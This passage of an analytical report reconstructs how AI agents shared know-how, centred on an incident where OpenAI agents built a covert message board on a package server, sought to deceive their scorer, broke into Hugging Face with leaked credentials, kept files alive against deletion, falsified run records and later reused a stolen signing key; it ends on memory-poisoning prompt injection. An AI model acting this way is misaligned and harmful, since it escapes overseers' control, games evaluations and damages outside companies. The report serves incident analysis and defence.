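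Some reports also contained invented results, a risk that working code doesn't carry. In some cases, the step that repaired broken code had deleted the core of the method, and the program just printed a plausible accuracy. The researchers checked the code by hand before they published any figures, but a laboratory that relied on the text of such a report would have had little reason to doubt it.

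### More attempts, more computation or better search

A group of agents can improve without its members learning from each other. If ten agents attempt a problem separately and someone keeps the best answer, the group will probably beat a single agent. An experiment shows that a capability spread only if an agent does better with something another agent wrote than it would have with just its own records and the same resources.

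Schmidgall and Moor's test of three laboratories working in parallel shows how easily these explanations get mixed up. The laboratories shared their reports, and their best method reached 79.8%, compared with 78.2% for the single laboratory. But they wrote 120 reports instead of 40, at about three times the cost, and the best of 120 attempts will usually beat the best of 40 even without sharing. Schmidgall and Moor also ran three more laboratories separately, one at a time, which gives a fairer comparison. The connected laboratories averaged 78.7% and the separate ones 77.4%, a difference of six or seven problems out of 500, with only three laboratories on each side.

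The connected laboratories were faster, reaching 76.2% after seven reports, while the single laboratory needed 23. But the seven seem to be per laboratory, which would make about 21 in total. If so, sharing let the laboratories do roughly the same amount of work in parallel.

Yamanaka, Miyashita and colleagues (2026), researchers at the storage manufacturer Kioxia, tested this more directly in *Revolutionizing Long-Term Memory in AI*. Ten agents with a shared memory answered 50 questions each, and one agent with its own memory answered 500. Both arrangements succeeded 62% of the time. With sharing, each agent did a tenth of the work, but the group learned no more from 500 attempts than the single agent did. The agents appear to have gone through the same 50 questions in different orders, so some of the benefit in both arrangements may have come from finding an earlier solution to the same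 question in memory.

An agent that answers better after 50 questions because it can read about 450 attempts by others has gained something from them, so this result doesn't count against transfer. The result suggests, though, that a shared library of this kind mainly saves time, and that one agent could build an equally good one if it worked for long enough. Agents with different models or tools might add something that one agent would never find, but the experiment didn't test that.

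Better search is a separate and important explanation for the ALFWorld results. Similarity search raised success by 8.0 points, and the best ranking model added another 9.2 using the same repository, so more than half of the total gain came from choosing records better. Kim and colleagues did not test an agent that searched only its own records with the same ranking model, so their experiment can't show how much of the gain required other agents' records. ALFWorld success also rose as the repository grew, but they kept the mix of writers the same, so they tested the effect of having more records and not whether a variety of writers helps.

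*Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has the best control for search. It compares agents that could search only their own user's stored experience with agents that could also search experience from other users' agents. Both groups used the same search method and could retrieve at most five entries, so sharing didn't give agents more entries to read. With four models, sharing raised success on website steps by 2.4 to 4.1 points and on personal errands, such as deliveries and travel, by 1.3 to 2.5 points. On a coding test, the gains ranged from 0.2 to 2.9 points.

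These gains are modest but consistent, and they are the clearest evidence here that agents benefit from what other agents wrote. The design of the website test does favour sharing, because the researchers removed each user's own experience of the site being tested. Hu and colleagues found that sharing helped most when an agent had little relevant experience. When they also gave agents other users' personal preferences, marked as belonging to someone else, average success on the errands was lower with all four models than when agents shared experience alone. *MemCo* (2026) makes a similar point about agents in different environments, where the value of shared experience can depend on the environment and the decision at hand.

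Extra computation is easier to rule out as an explanation in the Minecraft experiment. Groups with sharing made 164 model calls per game night and groups without it made 150, and every agent played for the same number of days. The weakness of this test is that it included few groups. The same study also compared the full system with agents that had no lasting memory, which never obtained obsidian. That result is more striking, but the comparison is much less balanced because the full system processed about four times as much text and added private memory, nightly reviews and sharing all at once.

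Adding more agents doesn't seem to guarantee further progress either. Yuan and colleagues tried groups of three, five and eight agents running on GLM-5.3-Flash, and all ended at about the same point after 30 days, even though the larger groups had more writers. With only one run of each size, they could have missed a real difference.

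## The package repository that OpenAI's agents turned into a common store

Researchers built the libraries in the previous section for sharing, but in July 2026 agents at OpenAI made one for themselves. About 1,200 of them, each with its own task and sandbox, discovered that they could leave messages and files for each other on a server that OpenAI had provided for installing software. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mostly hoping to learn how to pass a test.

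Two accounts, both published on August 26, 2026, reconstruct what happened. OpenAI wrote a technical report and summarized it in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) wrote the outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. The three spent six days at OpenAI and mostly studied events from July 7 to 13, so OpenAI is the only first-hand source for May and June.

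### Separate sandboxes, one server

OpenAI ran each agent in its own sandbox, and many sandboxes had no internet access. But agents often need to install software packages, so OpenAI hosted a package repository inside its research network, using JFrog's Artifactory. Artifactory could download packages from the internet, and it cached copies of them.

The sandboxes kept the agents out of each other's environments, but all the agents connected to the same server. Many of them shared a credential, which let them add files as well as download packages. Agents could find anything the others added, so the repository was a shared store from the start. OpenAI found that agents built their first message board with the credential they had been given, without exploiting any vulnerability.

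In early July, OpenAI stopped giving the credential to new runs, but within days agents had found another way to leave text in the cache. According to Wijk and colleagues, this took only the minimal permissions needed to install packages. As they understand it, Artifactory isn't designed to keep its users' activity separate or to stop them communicating. The underlying weakness was that every agent could write to and browse the same storage area.

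Agents could learn about each other from this cache even when none of them was trying to communicate. Ordinary package requests left entries in it, so an agent that looked through it could tell that others were working at the same time.

### From a stray file to a message board

On May 8, during a training run, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it couldn't open without internet access. It tried to get Artifactory to reach outside resources for it. The attempt failed but left a file on the server. That file may not have mattered much, because OpenAI's list of events includes an earlier agent-written file, from April 20, and OpenAI doesn't report that any later agent read the one from May 8.

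The first request to other agents came on May 12, when an agent in another training run couldn't get a protein database file it needed. It reasoned that an agent in a different environment might have the file, so it left a note on the server naming the file and asking others to "upload if found!" The agent didn't expect this to work, but from the next day, other agents exploring the server found notes of this kind and began to write their own. Even an unanswered note could spread the practice, because it showed that other agents existed and that the server could carry messages.

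By May 26, agents were using a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, relying partly on information from the notes. Around the same time, a team inside OpenAI noticed some cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. The notes also outlasted the runs that produced them. A model OpenAI began training on June 11 could benefit from messages that earlier models had left, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference.

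On June 26, agents gained administrator rights on the server. A security alert the next day led OpenAI's responders to the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. Heavy use by agents made the server unavailable on July 4. OpenAI replaced it with a fresh copy on July 6, which erased the messages, and allowed tests to resume on July 7. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet understand the board's significance.

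The next test was ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent has to use a particular vulnerability to break into a program and retrieve a flag, a piece of data that proves it succeeded. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. Most of those involved in the later attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. About 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, with some of its safeguards switched off.

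On July 8, one of these agents found it could add entries to the rebuilt server's cache. Seven hours later, after concluding that its task was impossible, it realized it could use them to ask other agents for help. At about 23:00 UTC it posted a request for ideas, which became the first message on the main board. It later called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task.

Other agents had started a smaller board elsewhere on the same server about five hours earlier, and PHASEONE10841 didn't know about it. So agents came up with the idea at least twice in one day, without one copying the other. This is less surprising given that they ran on the same or similar models, faced similar problems and had access to the same server, and that OpenAI had trained the research model while the earlier boards were in use.

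### How the board grew

Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. After six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953. By the end of July 13, the total had reached about 1,200 agents.

Part of this growth came from OpenAI launching more agents. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the later arrivals came from new batches started on July 10 and 11. The adoption figures therefore reflect how many agents were running and looking for help, as well as how persuasive they found the board. Even at the board's peak, only a small share of the agents OpenAI had launched were involved.

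Agents usually found the board while searching Artifactory for a way to cheat on their own tasks, so PHASEONE10841 didn't have to advertise it. They often understood very terse messages immediately. The investigators think this may be because the writers and readers were instances of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. PHASEONE10841 apparently thought the others had discovered messaging independently.

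Copies of the board contain about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files. More than half of the messages shared information or ideas, and over a quarter asked questions or made requests. Most of the files were compressed bundles, but hundreds were separate programs. Some agents with identical tasks formed teams, while others worked on problems that affected all the agents.

At first, many messages concerned legitimate solutions to the tasks, although the agents weren't supposed to be working together. By July 10, most were about deceiving the system that would score their answers. By the afternoon of July 11, about 60% of the messages and files on the board related to the attack on Hugging Face.

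### A dossier for a successor

About ten hours after the board began, a new agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger remaining compute budget. It asked for the older agent's notes. PHASEONE10841 reasoned that the newcomer "can take over research" and posted a file of its findings and unfinished projects.

This is one of the clearest cases of transfer in the incident, because the investigators could see how the successor used the file. The successor noted in its reasoning that it didn't need to check a certain piece of source code, because its predecessor had confirmed that somebody had already inspected it. It also learned that other agents were already exploring an outside computer that might be useful. Through the file, a run with little budget left passed its work to one that could continue for much longer.

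The successor soon decided to delegate and sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, roughly 10% of all those on the board while it was active. Many recipients passed parts of the work on. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received an assignment directly or indirectly from the successor. The dossier doesn't fully explain this, since the larger budget and the successor's own decisions also mattered.

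The predecessor also passed on a mistake. Within hours of the first message, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without breaking into the program. But the paper describing ExploitGym led them to believe that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, so PHASEONE10841 told its successor that the known method would fail. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, and an agent could have passed just by submitting the flag.

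The successor therefore set out to solve a problem that didn't exist, and organized hundreds of other agents to help. Agents warned newcomers not to look at the flag for their own task, because they thought seeing it would disqualify them. The successor might have made the same mistake by reading the paper itself. Still, the board made it easy for one misunderstanding to shape the work of many agents, much as a wrong note written in good faith can mislead the next reader of a skill library.

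### A discovery that hundreds took up

The attack on Hugging Face also began with a request. On the morning of July 9, PHASEONE10841 found that Hugging Face hosted a restricted dataset of earlier runs on a related benchmark and asked on the board whether anyone had credentials for the site. About a day later, an agent with the handle 38148c found credentials that their owners had accidentally exposed on the internet, checked that they worked, and posted them. OpenAI counts 14 of them, while Wijk and colleagues mention two.

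This produced little for most of July 10, as agents requested access to private datasets and ran into obstacles. At 04:38 UTC on July 11, 38148c found a flaw in how Hugging Face processed uploaded datasets, which made one of its servers return private information. Twenty-six minutes later, live credentials for Hugging Face's internal systems were on the board.

Another agent reproduced the result and posted its own version. A third agent, which had been working on a different project, decided this was more important. It posted an alert and created a place on the board to organize the work. The share of agents on the board participating in the attack rose quickly from about 20%. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined, although some may have taken part only briefly.

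The reproduction gave later readers evidence that the method worked for someone other than its discoverer, and probably something easier to reuse. But Wijk and colleagues didn't test what would have happened without it, and within a few hours the alert and the stolen credentials had also appeared and many others were joining.

By about 16:00, an agent called JAN183411 could run its own commands on a Hugging Face server. It became one of several coordinators, assigning other agents to different parts of the attack. In less than 13 hours, the agents went from controlling part of one server to having administrative or similarly deep access to several groups of machines. They ran code on 41 servers, obtained limited internal data and downloaded four private code repositories.

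The attack slowed at about 01:30 on July 12, when many agents stopped running at once, including all eleven that the investigators' AI classifier had ranked as the most important coordinators. The investigators don't know why, but they suspect that an outside process ended the runs. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13.

### Methods, passwords and borrowed goals

The board carried know-how, access and behaviour, often within the same few hours. The know-how included the discovery about uploaded datasets, which several agents reproduced. An agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol later reproduced the more powerful method that let agents run commands on Hugging Face's servers. This shows that a method could pass between models, although the two models came from the same company and probably had much in common.

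Another agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol used a Hugging Face credential from the board to read ten protected rows of a dataset. Hugging Face cancelled its credentials on July 13. One agent found that a credential no longer worked and posted a notice for the others. The methods and programs the agents had shared were still there, and later agents recovered and used some of them on July 19.

Behaviour is harder to trace, because agents on the same model may do the same thing without copying each other. Personal mailboxes seem to have spread through both independent invention and copying. An agent created the first known mailbox on the evening of July 9 and announced it, but nobody ever posted in it. About five hours later, a different agent had the same idea, apparently independently, because the main message list had become too long. The practice then spread. One agent looked at another's mailbox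 seven minutes after it appeared and explicitly decided to follow the "new convention".

Agents also adopted rules for working together, such as asking others to hold off while they used something, or announcing a plan and waiting for a veto. In one team, the agent responsible for a shared file stopped responding after the file disappeared. A teammate looked at how the group had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown and restored the file when nobody objected. The rules didn't always work well. One agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, and went ahead when no one replied.

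Agents also took on goals unrelated to their assignments. Many recognized that attacking Hugging Face was outside their instructions. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." OpenAI describes another that stopped because it recognized that running unauthorized code on Hugging Face would be wrong. A different agent then set it a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead. OpenAI lists this tendency to adopt other agents' goals among the four patterns of misbehaviour that contributed to the incident.

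Restraint could spread in the same way. One agent considered using an email account it had found on a compromised machine to write to the owner of a private dataset, but asked on the board first. Another agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first dropped the idea. The restraint was narrow, since both agents were using a hacked machine at the time and the one that objected was 38148c.

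It isn't clear how much the attack depended on agents doing what other agents wanted. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labelled 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, 25 as responding to an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. An agent could have several reasons, and the investigators did not check the labels carefully. If the labels are roughly right, most agents joined because the attack seemed useful for their own test, and relatively few because another agent had told them to.

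### Who went looking for help

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 are 22% of the benchmark, but OpenAI found that they made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Some of them were probably impossible, because a program can have a vulnerability that nobody can use to retrieve the flag. ExploitGym's creators estimate that this is true of roughly 30% to 40% of all the benchmark's tasks.

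An agent that could solve its task had little reason to search the package server for a way out, and its run ended once it submitted an answer. The agents still running were the stuck ones, and those with large budgets had more time to find the board. OpenAI found that agents using more reasoning effort were more likely to participate.

The 93% figure describes the tasks that came up on the board. It doesn't give the share of agents with unsolvable tasks that went there, so it doesn't show that such a task was enough to make an agent misbehave. It does suggest that the board's readers had unusually similar needs, since nearly all of them had a reason to want a general way to get a passing score without solving the task. A method that one agent discovered was therefore likely to interest hundreds of others, which isn't true of a typical skill in a library that serves many kinds of work.

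Comparing agents that used the board with agents that didn't would also be a poor way to measure the board's effect, because those that used it mostly had harder tasks.

### Could one agent have done it alone?

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group reached several milestones even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. OpenAI goes further, saying that pooling work amplified the agents' capabilities "well beyond what any individual agent might achieve alone". Neither tested its claim with a controlled comparison.

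The investigators couldn't run such a test because OpenAI had deactivated the research model after the incident and didn't give them access to it. Yamanaka and colleagues' single agent matched a group of ten. One agent with the combined budget of all the agents on the board might likewise have found many of the same things, but more slowly.

The early steps of the attack on Hugging Face don't settle how much it depended on sharing. The same agent, 38148c, found both the exposed credentials and the flaw that let the agents in. It might never have looked at Hugging Face if it hadn't been following up a request from the board, but it doesn't seem to have needed a group to make either discovery. With tens of thousands of agents running, there was also a good chance that one of them would find something. Sharing made the biggest difference afterwards, when hundreds of agents could use one agent's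 discovery.

The argument is stronger for a few other projects, because the setup made them impossible for one agent in a single run, however much time it had. Submitting an answer ended an agent's run, so no agent could learn how the scorer had treated its own submission. On the board, agents close to the end of their budgets volunteered to collect information about the scoring process and have it sent to the others after they had stopped. Many attempts failed or raised false alarms, but early on July 11 one of them revealed part of how the scorer started.

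The group could also learn from experiments that destroyed the agent running them, which a lone agent could not do. On July 9, an agent reported that its environment had crashed and restarted, apparently restoring the program it was supposed to attack. Others wanted to know whether they could cause this on purpose. One agent volunteered, announced what it was about to try and never reported back. Within ten minutes, the others had concluded that the damage was permanent and warned against repeating the test.

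It's less clear that these advantages of a shared store helped the agents reach their goal. The agents never found the general method of deceiving the scorer that they were looking for. Wijk and colleagues say it is difficult to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. One agent saw two waves of restarts, predicted another, and persuaded others to speed up their plans, but no wave came at the predicted time. OpenAI says none of this effort improved the agents' scores, since they already had the correct flags.

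The agents gained abilities and access that they would not have had separately, but used them on a problem that didn't need solving. A transfer gain measured only by test scores could be zero even though the board had made the agents much more dangerous to other companies. For someone running a server, the number of agents that can use a stolen credential matters more than whether any passed ExploitGym.

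The evidence also has limits. The investigators had about 1,300 records of individual runs, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and only six days on site. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis, and the investigators sometimes took a while to notice the agents' mistakes. One agent missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of records. The investigators also warn that the AI analysts tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying, and may have made the group look more impressive and better coordinated than it was.

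This affects judgments about what the group achieved more than estimates of the board's size. Simple pattern searches produced the counts of messages and files, and a check on 100 random messages suggested that the records covered the great majority of the agents involved. Explanations of why an agent acted, or whether a contribution was important, depend much more on the AI analysts' reading. The agents had also cooperated on ways to falsify the records of their runs, and about 7% of the records contained small falsified passages, apparently all as tests.

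OpenAI could remove confidential information before publication, and the investigators acknowledge that they made some editing decisions partly because they wanted companies to cooperate with future investigations. They stand by their conclusions and say that OpenAI removed nothing important to them except where they note it.

### Permitted and improvised channels

OpenAI says that communication between agents "is not problematic behavior on its own", and it trains and sells systems in which several agents work together. In these systems, a model can divide one task among a small number of helpers and exchange information with them through an official tool. The July agents, by contrast, had separate tasks and made their own channel, which OpenAI had not approved or arranged to supervise.

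That distinction seems reasonable. Hu and colleagues' agents benefited from other users' experience, and giving up those gains because another group of agents misused a package server would make little sense. But an official channel solves only part of the problem. An approved tool could also carry a bad instruction, and OpenAI found that agents did not consistently distrust goals that other agents passed to them. OpenAI now plans to train agents to better resist messages from sources they can't verify.

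Agents from another company also found a way to share between separate runs that month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models. The institute ran the test 122 times with seven models and found unauthorized actions in 10 runs, most of which involved Anthropic's Mythos 5.

In one case, an agent left public messages on GitHub, a website for sharing code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It also left instructions for using accounts and files it had created. Later agents found and used these. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, a Mythos 5 agent had deliberately published the login details of its own GitHub account so that others could reuse it.

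This exchange was much smaller than the one at OpenAI, and AISI doesn't report that it helped any agent complete the challenge. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, so they could share files through a public website. Unlike OpenAI's agents, they didn't need a shared internal server or a flaw in one.

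## What survived when the shared files were deleted

Before the attack on Hugging Face began, OpenAI had already cleared its agents' message board once. After the outage on July 4, responders found that someone had taken over the package server. They took it offline, kept its storage for the investigation and had a replacement running by 01:16 UTC on July 6. Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7. By about 17:00 on July 8, agents on the new server were leaving messages for each other again.

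OpenAI's responders had focused on the break-in. They closed the flaw that had given agents administrator rights, revoked the agents' credentials and restricted the kinds of request that agents could send to the server. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) described an attempt to curb the messaging that only partly worked, but OpenAI said that clearing the board was a side effect of rebuilding the server. The leaders of the response had missed the board's significance, so they had little reason to check whether it would come back.

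The agents had been writing messages inside files. Scientific American noted that they then switched to putting messages in the names of folders, which they could still create.

The wipe seems to have removed the old board's messages. OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that it erased all of them, and neither account mentions a later agent reading one. But what agents learn from a shared store can persist in files that a clean-up misses, in copies on other servers, and in the weights of a model trained while the store is in use. Missed files and outside copies mattered mostly later in July. Training is the most likely of the three to have helped agents recreate the board on July 8, although they may simply have had the same idea again.

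### Keys left in the cache

Nobody cleaned the new server after Hugging Face locked the agents out on July 13, because OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible. The agents' messages, programs and stolen credentials stayed on it.

On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found some of this material during another test. Their model was from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next model, but had different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour. OpenAI says the agents found a stolen signing key, which the server used to mark its access passes as genuine, in a part of the cache that anyone on the network could read. They also found code for making new passes and what they needed to decrypt the key. With these they regained administrator access to the server, and agents then took control of a research computing cluster.

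This is unusually clear evidence of transfer, because an agent can think of leaving a note without any help but can't guess a secret key. The key was also more useful than an ordinary password, because an agent that holds it can make a new administrator pass whenever the operator cancels the last one. IANS Research's *Black Hat* (2026) quotes OpenAI's Eric Wallace saying that when one model finds a way in, "it can leave the door open for other agents". He was describing methods that agents had shared before the wipe, but his remark fits July 19 even better.

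The later agents also picked up at least one working practice, signing their messages. On July 13, an agent accidentally posted under another agent's name, and some agents began attaching cryptographic signatures to prove who had written each message. By the end of that day, 19 agents had published keys for checking signatures and sent 429 signed messages between them. Wijk and colleagues found that a later group rediscovered the board, adopted the scheme and sent many more signed messages. The researchers did not study this group further because it fell outside the period they had agreed to investigate.

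Some leftover files could have affected programs that never read the board. In work that began on July 9, an agent got the server to store the agents' own version of a software image (a packaged environment for running a program) under the name of a trusted one. Anything that later requested the trusted image could have received and run the agents' version instead. OpenAI found no evidence that this happened. A search only for messages would have missed the file.

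### Copies on other companies' servers

From July 9 to 13, the agents also stored programs, credentials and data in an account on an outside storage platform, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. They accessed the account with a user's login details that were already exposed on the internet. They put other files, including a private archive that one agent had encrypted and split into five parts, in public datasets on Hugging Face.

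The board can't have come back from the storage account, because the agents didn't start using that account until a day later. Some older material could have survived the wipe. On May 26, agents in a training run had created a repository and small relay programs on Hugging Face, which a new server at OpenAI would not have affected. OpenAI has no evidence that these played any part in the July attack. Its list of events also includes agents coordinating on a second Artifactory server on June 17, but not whether responders cleared that server in July.

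Outside copies are harder to remove because the company running the agents doesn't control them. AISI stopped its test runs and isolated the machines within an hour of declaring its own incident in July, but it still had to work with GitHub to remove what an agent had left there. Deleting a public file also doesn't remove any copies people have already downloaded.

Deleting everything immediately would also have destroyed useful evidence. On July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved from the outside account and contacted the company, which had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to its own break-in. The overlap helped the two companies realize they were probably investigating the same incident.

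### What training may have carried over

OpenAI trained the research model by reinforcement learning while the earlier boards were in use. Reinforcement learning makes behaviour that earns a reward more likely. If an agent solved its task with an answer from another agent's note, the reward could strengthen its tendency to look for notes. That tendency would remain in the weights after someone deleted the note.

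After the incident, OpenAI used automated monitors to search the written reasoning from one of the training runs that had contributed to the model. The overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly flat during the run, but the rate of serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to, rose sharply. OpenAI says agents used improvised channels only rarely in training. This often began when an agent left itself a note or tested a system. Another agent then found the note and worked out that there were other agents. In OpenAI's invented example, an agent writes a web address that contains the answer to one test question and a request for the answer to another.

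OpenAI believes this started with its official collaboration tool. Cooperating through the tool helped the model succeed at some training tasks. The model then apparently began looking for ways to cooperate even without the tool. Rewards reinforced the habit, which probably made a message board on the package server a more obvious idea in July.

In the simplest version of this explanation, rewards taught agents to contact each other, so more of them should have done so as training went on. The rate stayed flat, but agents went further once they were in contact. That is still a trained change, and arguably a more worrying one, but the flat rate suggests that agents were willing to communicate from early in the run. The review covered one run, and OpenAI had improved its monitors with hindsight to look for this kind of behaviour.

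From Wijk and colleagues' account, the new board looks more like a fresh idea than one learned in training. PHASEONE10841 didn't know about the smaller board that other agents had already started, and it took about seven hours to see that the folders it could create might carry messages. By then it had noticed traces of other agents' package requests, and it wrote in its reasoning, "Could communicate via cache names!" An agent that had learned in training to use this server as a message board might have thought of it sooner.

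Training could still have affected PHASEONE10841's behaviour even if the model didn't know about another board. Training can make a model more likely to have an idea without leaving any memory of where the idea came from. PHASEONE10841 could have worked everything out from what it saw and still have been much more inclined to do so than a model with different training. Wijk and colleagues' investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, so their account doesn't contradict OpenAI's.

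### How to tell the explanations apart

If exposure to the earlier boards mattered, versions of the model saved late in training should start new boards more often than versions saved before the exposure. A model trained on the original server should also start new boards more often than one trained the same way on a server where agents couldn't leave notes.

If the collaboration tool was the main cause, a model trained with it should try to contact other agents even if it has never encountered an improvised board, and should do this much more often than a model trained without the tool.

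If the agents mostly reasoned from their situation, either kind of training should make little difference. Any sufficiently capable model with an impossible task should have the idea when it can see signs that others are using the same server, and less often when those signs are hidden.

Agents probably didn't need exposure to message boards to behave this way, judging by what happened in May. The agent that asked for a missing protein file on May 12 had no known message board to learn from. The agent that left messages on GitHub during AISI's test ran on Anthropic's Mythos 5, so it is unlikely to have learned the behaviour from OpenAI's boards. Neither case rules out the collaboration tool as an explanation, since Anthropic may also train its models to work together.

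Agents reached the internet faster in July than in May. In May, they first succeeded in using the server to reach the internet two weeks after the first request on it. In July, they reached the internet about three hours after the start of the earliest runs that Wijk and colleagues examined, before the main board existed. Training on the May episode could explain the difference. But in July OpenAI was also running tens of thousands of agents on hacking tasks, some with very large budgets, and they would probably have found a way out faster than agents filling in spreadsheets even without that training.

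At least one method appeared both before and after the wipe. A record from June 26 shows an agent discovering that others were using "properties", labels attached to stored items, as a bulletin board. Some agents also used the labels this way in July. This could be a trained habit, but the labels were an obvious place to write on that server, so agents could easily have rediscovered them after the wipe.

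A match in some arbitrary detail, such as an odd abbreviation with no practical purpose, would be better evidence because it would be much harder to put down to coincidence. Agents began almost all their messages on the main July board with "zz". Wijk and colleagues think they did this because it moved messages to the top of the list, and that PHASEONE10841 may have got the idea from a repository called "zzhacked". Finding the same prefix on the June board would prove little, because agents could have adopted such a useful prefix independently on each board. OpenAI kept the old server's storage, so it may be able to check for an arbitrary match.

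OpenAI could settle more by running saved versions of the model from before and after the exposure on the same impossible tasks, in a sealed copy of the server, with other agents' traces visible in half the runs. It could also test the collaboration tool explanation by including a model trained without the tool. Outsiders can't run this experiment because OpenAI doesn't give them access to the model.

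For now, it seems most likely that training made the agents more willing to cooperate and the package server gave them an easy way to do it. Exposure to the earlier boards may have contributed, but the board could have returned without it. Anyone cleaning up after a similar incident still has to assume that the model may have retained what it learned from the deleted files, because nobody can yet rule this out.

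### What a full clean-up has to cover

A clean-up therefore has to deal with files, copies, credentials, running agents and any models trained during the exposure. In early July, OpenAI's response covered only some of these. Its response after the alert on July 19 went much further:

| What can carry the exchange on | July 5–7 | From July 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Files on the server | Replaced the server, which wiped the board | Disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages; began rebuilding the compromised cluster and its storage |
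| Copies elsewhere | No removal reported | Began preserving and removing files from the outside storage account |
| Credentials | Revoked agents' credentials; stopped giving new runs the shared one | Removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created |
| Running agents | Paused a number of tests, then resumed them | Stopped the ExploitGym runs and blocked new ones; shut down six groups of programs that agents had started |
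| Models | Kept testing the research model | Shut down the model and its relatives; isolated the weights |

Cleanup should start with the running agents, because they can restore what is deleted. An agent that has read a message still has it in its context window and can post it again. On the July board, two agents agreed to help each other keep a modified file in the cache. Each ran a script that repeatedly checked for the file and restored it if it was missing, so that the file would survive if either agent crashed. Deleting the file would have achieved very little while either script was running.

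Stopping an agent may not stop the programs it started. Wijk and colleagues traced one message to a background script that posted it about three and a half hours after the agent's record ended. They suspect the record was incomplete and the agent was still running, but they couldn't rule out that the script had kept running after the agent stopped. Responders therefore need to shut down the whole environment an agent worked in.

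Removing 22 administrator accounts would not have kept out an agent with a valid signing key, because it could have used the key to create a new credential. OpenAI also blocked its research sandboxes from using Artifactory and later removed Artifactory from them, so a leftover credential would have been much less useful in the sandboxes.

Responders also have to find files that don't look like messages, such as the replaced software image. They may not want to delete everything they find. OpenAI disabled the 311 repositories, and Wijk and colleagues got most of their evidence about what the agents had written from a copy of the main board made on July 20. Such a copy is safe only if agents can't reach it.

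Models are the hardest part to clean up, because nobody can find a habit in the weights and delete it as they would a file. A company can withdraw the model, or try to train the habit out and then test whether it has gone. By July 23, OpenAI's staff had reported that every run using the research model's family had stopped, and on July 25 the company stopped all training and use of the model and models derived from it. But on July 29, staff found another little-used version and shut it down.

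Withdrawing the original model may not remove a tendency that another model has learned from its output. Companies often train one model on text written by another, and the second model could pick up the tendency without using the package server. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether the research model would have supplied training data for OpenAI's public models. OpenAI now plans to test internal models for misaligned behaviour when it uses them to train other models.

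## Poisoned memory in three benchmark studies

The agents on OpenAI's server searched for each other's notes, but an agent with persistent memory often doesn't have to search, because its scaffold loads stored notes into the context window. Anyone who can get a sentence into those notes can influence work that the agent does much later. An attacker can do this without access to the memory itself, by putting the sentence in an email, web page or document that the agent will read during an ordinary task.

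Security researchers call planted text of this kind a prompt injection. It works because a language model receives the user's request and the contents of a web page as one stream of text, and sometimes treats a sentence from the page as an instruction. If the agent has no memory, the sentence normally stops affecting it when the session ends. If the agent saves the sentence as a user preference or a company rule, it can retrieve the sentence in every later session where it seems relevant.

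### From a web page to a later action

Suppose an agent planning a trip reads a page of hotel reviews to which someone has added a line claiming that the user has a favourite hotel. For that line to affect a trip next month, the agent must save it, retrieve it and use it, just as it would a useful note, and the line must survive any summarizing and merging in between.

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) measured these stages in five memory systems. It has 155 series of tasks, each 3 to 60 sessions long, drawn from four kinds of work: office tasks, travel, banking and Slack messages. In 93 of the series, all the tasks are of one kind, and in 31 they are mixed. The other 31 repeat the mixed series with about 48 earlier conversations already in memory.

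In each session, the scaffold retrieves memories that match the user's request, the agent does the task, and the memory system processes a record of the session. The researchers add planted text to one tool result, usually in the first session, and don't intervene again, so the text can affect later sessions only through memory. The text contains a request for something easy to detect, such as a $10 transfer or a recommendation for a particular hotel.

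A language model then inspects the memory and judges whether the planted text survived word for word, in other words, in part or not at all. It makes the same judgement about whatever the system retrieves in each later session, and a separate check looks for the attacker's goal in the agent's actions and answers. The last two stages combine like this:

share of later sessions with the attack = (share where the system retrieves the text) × (share of those where the agent acts on it)

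The published figures match this to within rounding, so the agent carried out the attack essentially only in sessions where the judge found planted text among the retrieved memories.

These are the rates, in percent, for the 93 single-kind series with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent. The first number in each pair is for a plain version of the text, and the second is for a tuned version, which another model had revised repeatedly to suit the memory system.

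| Memory system | Saved | Retrieved in later sessions | Acted on once retrieved | Acted on in all later sessions | Runs with any later attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
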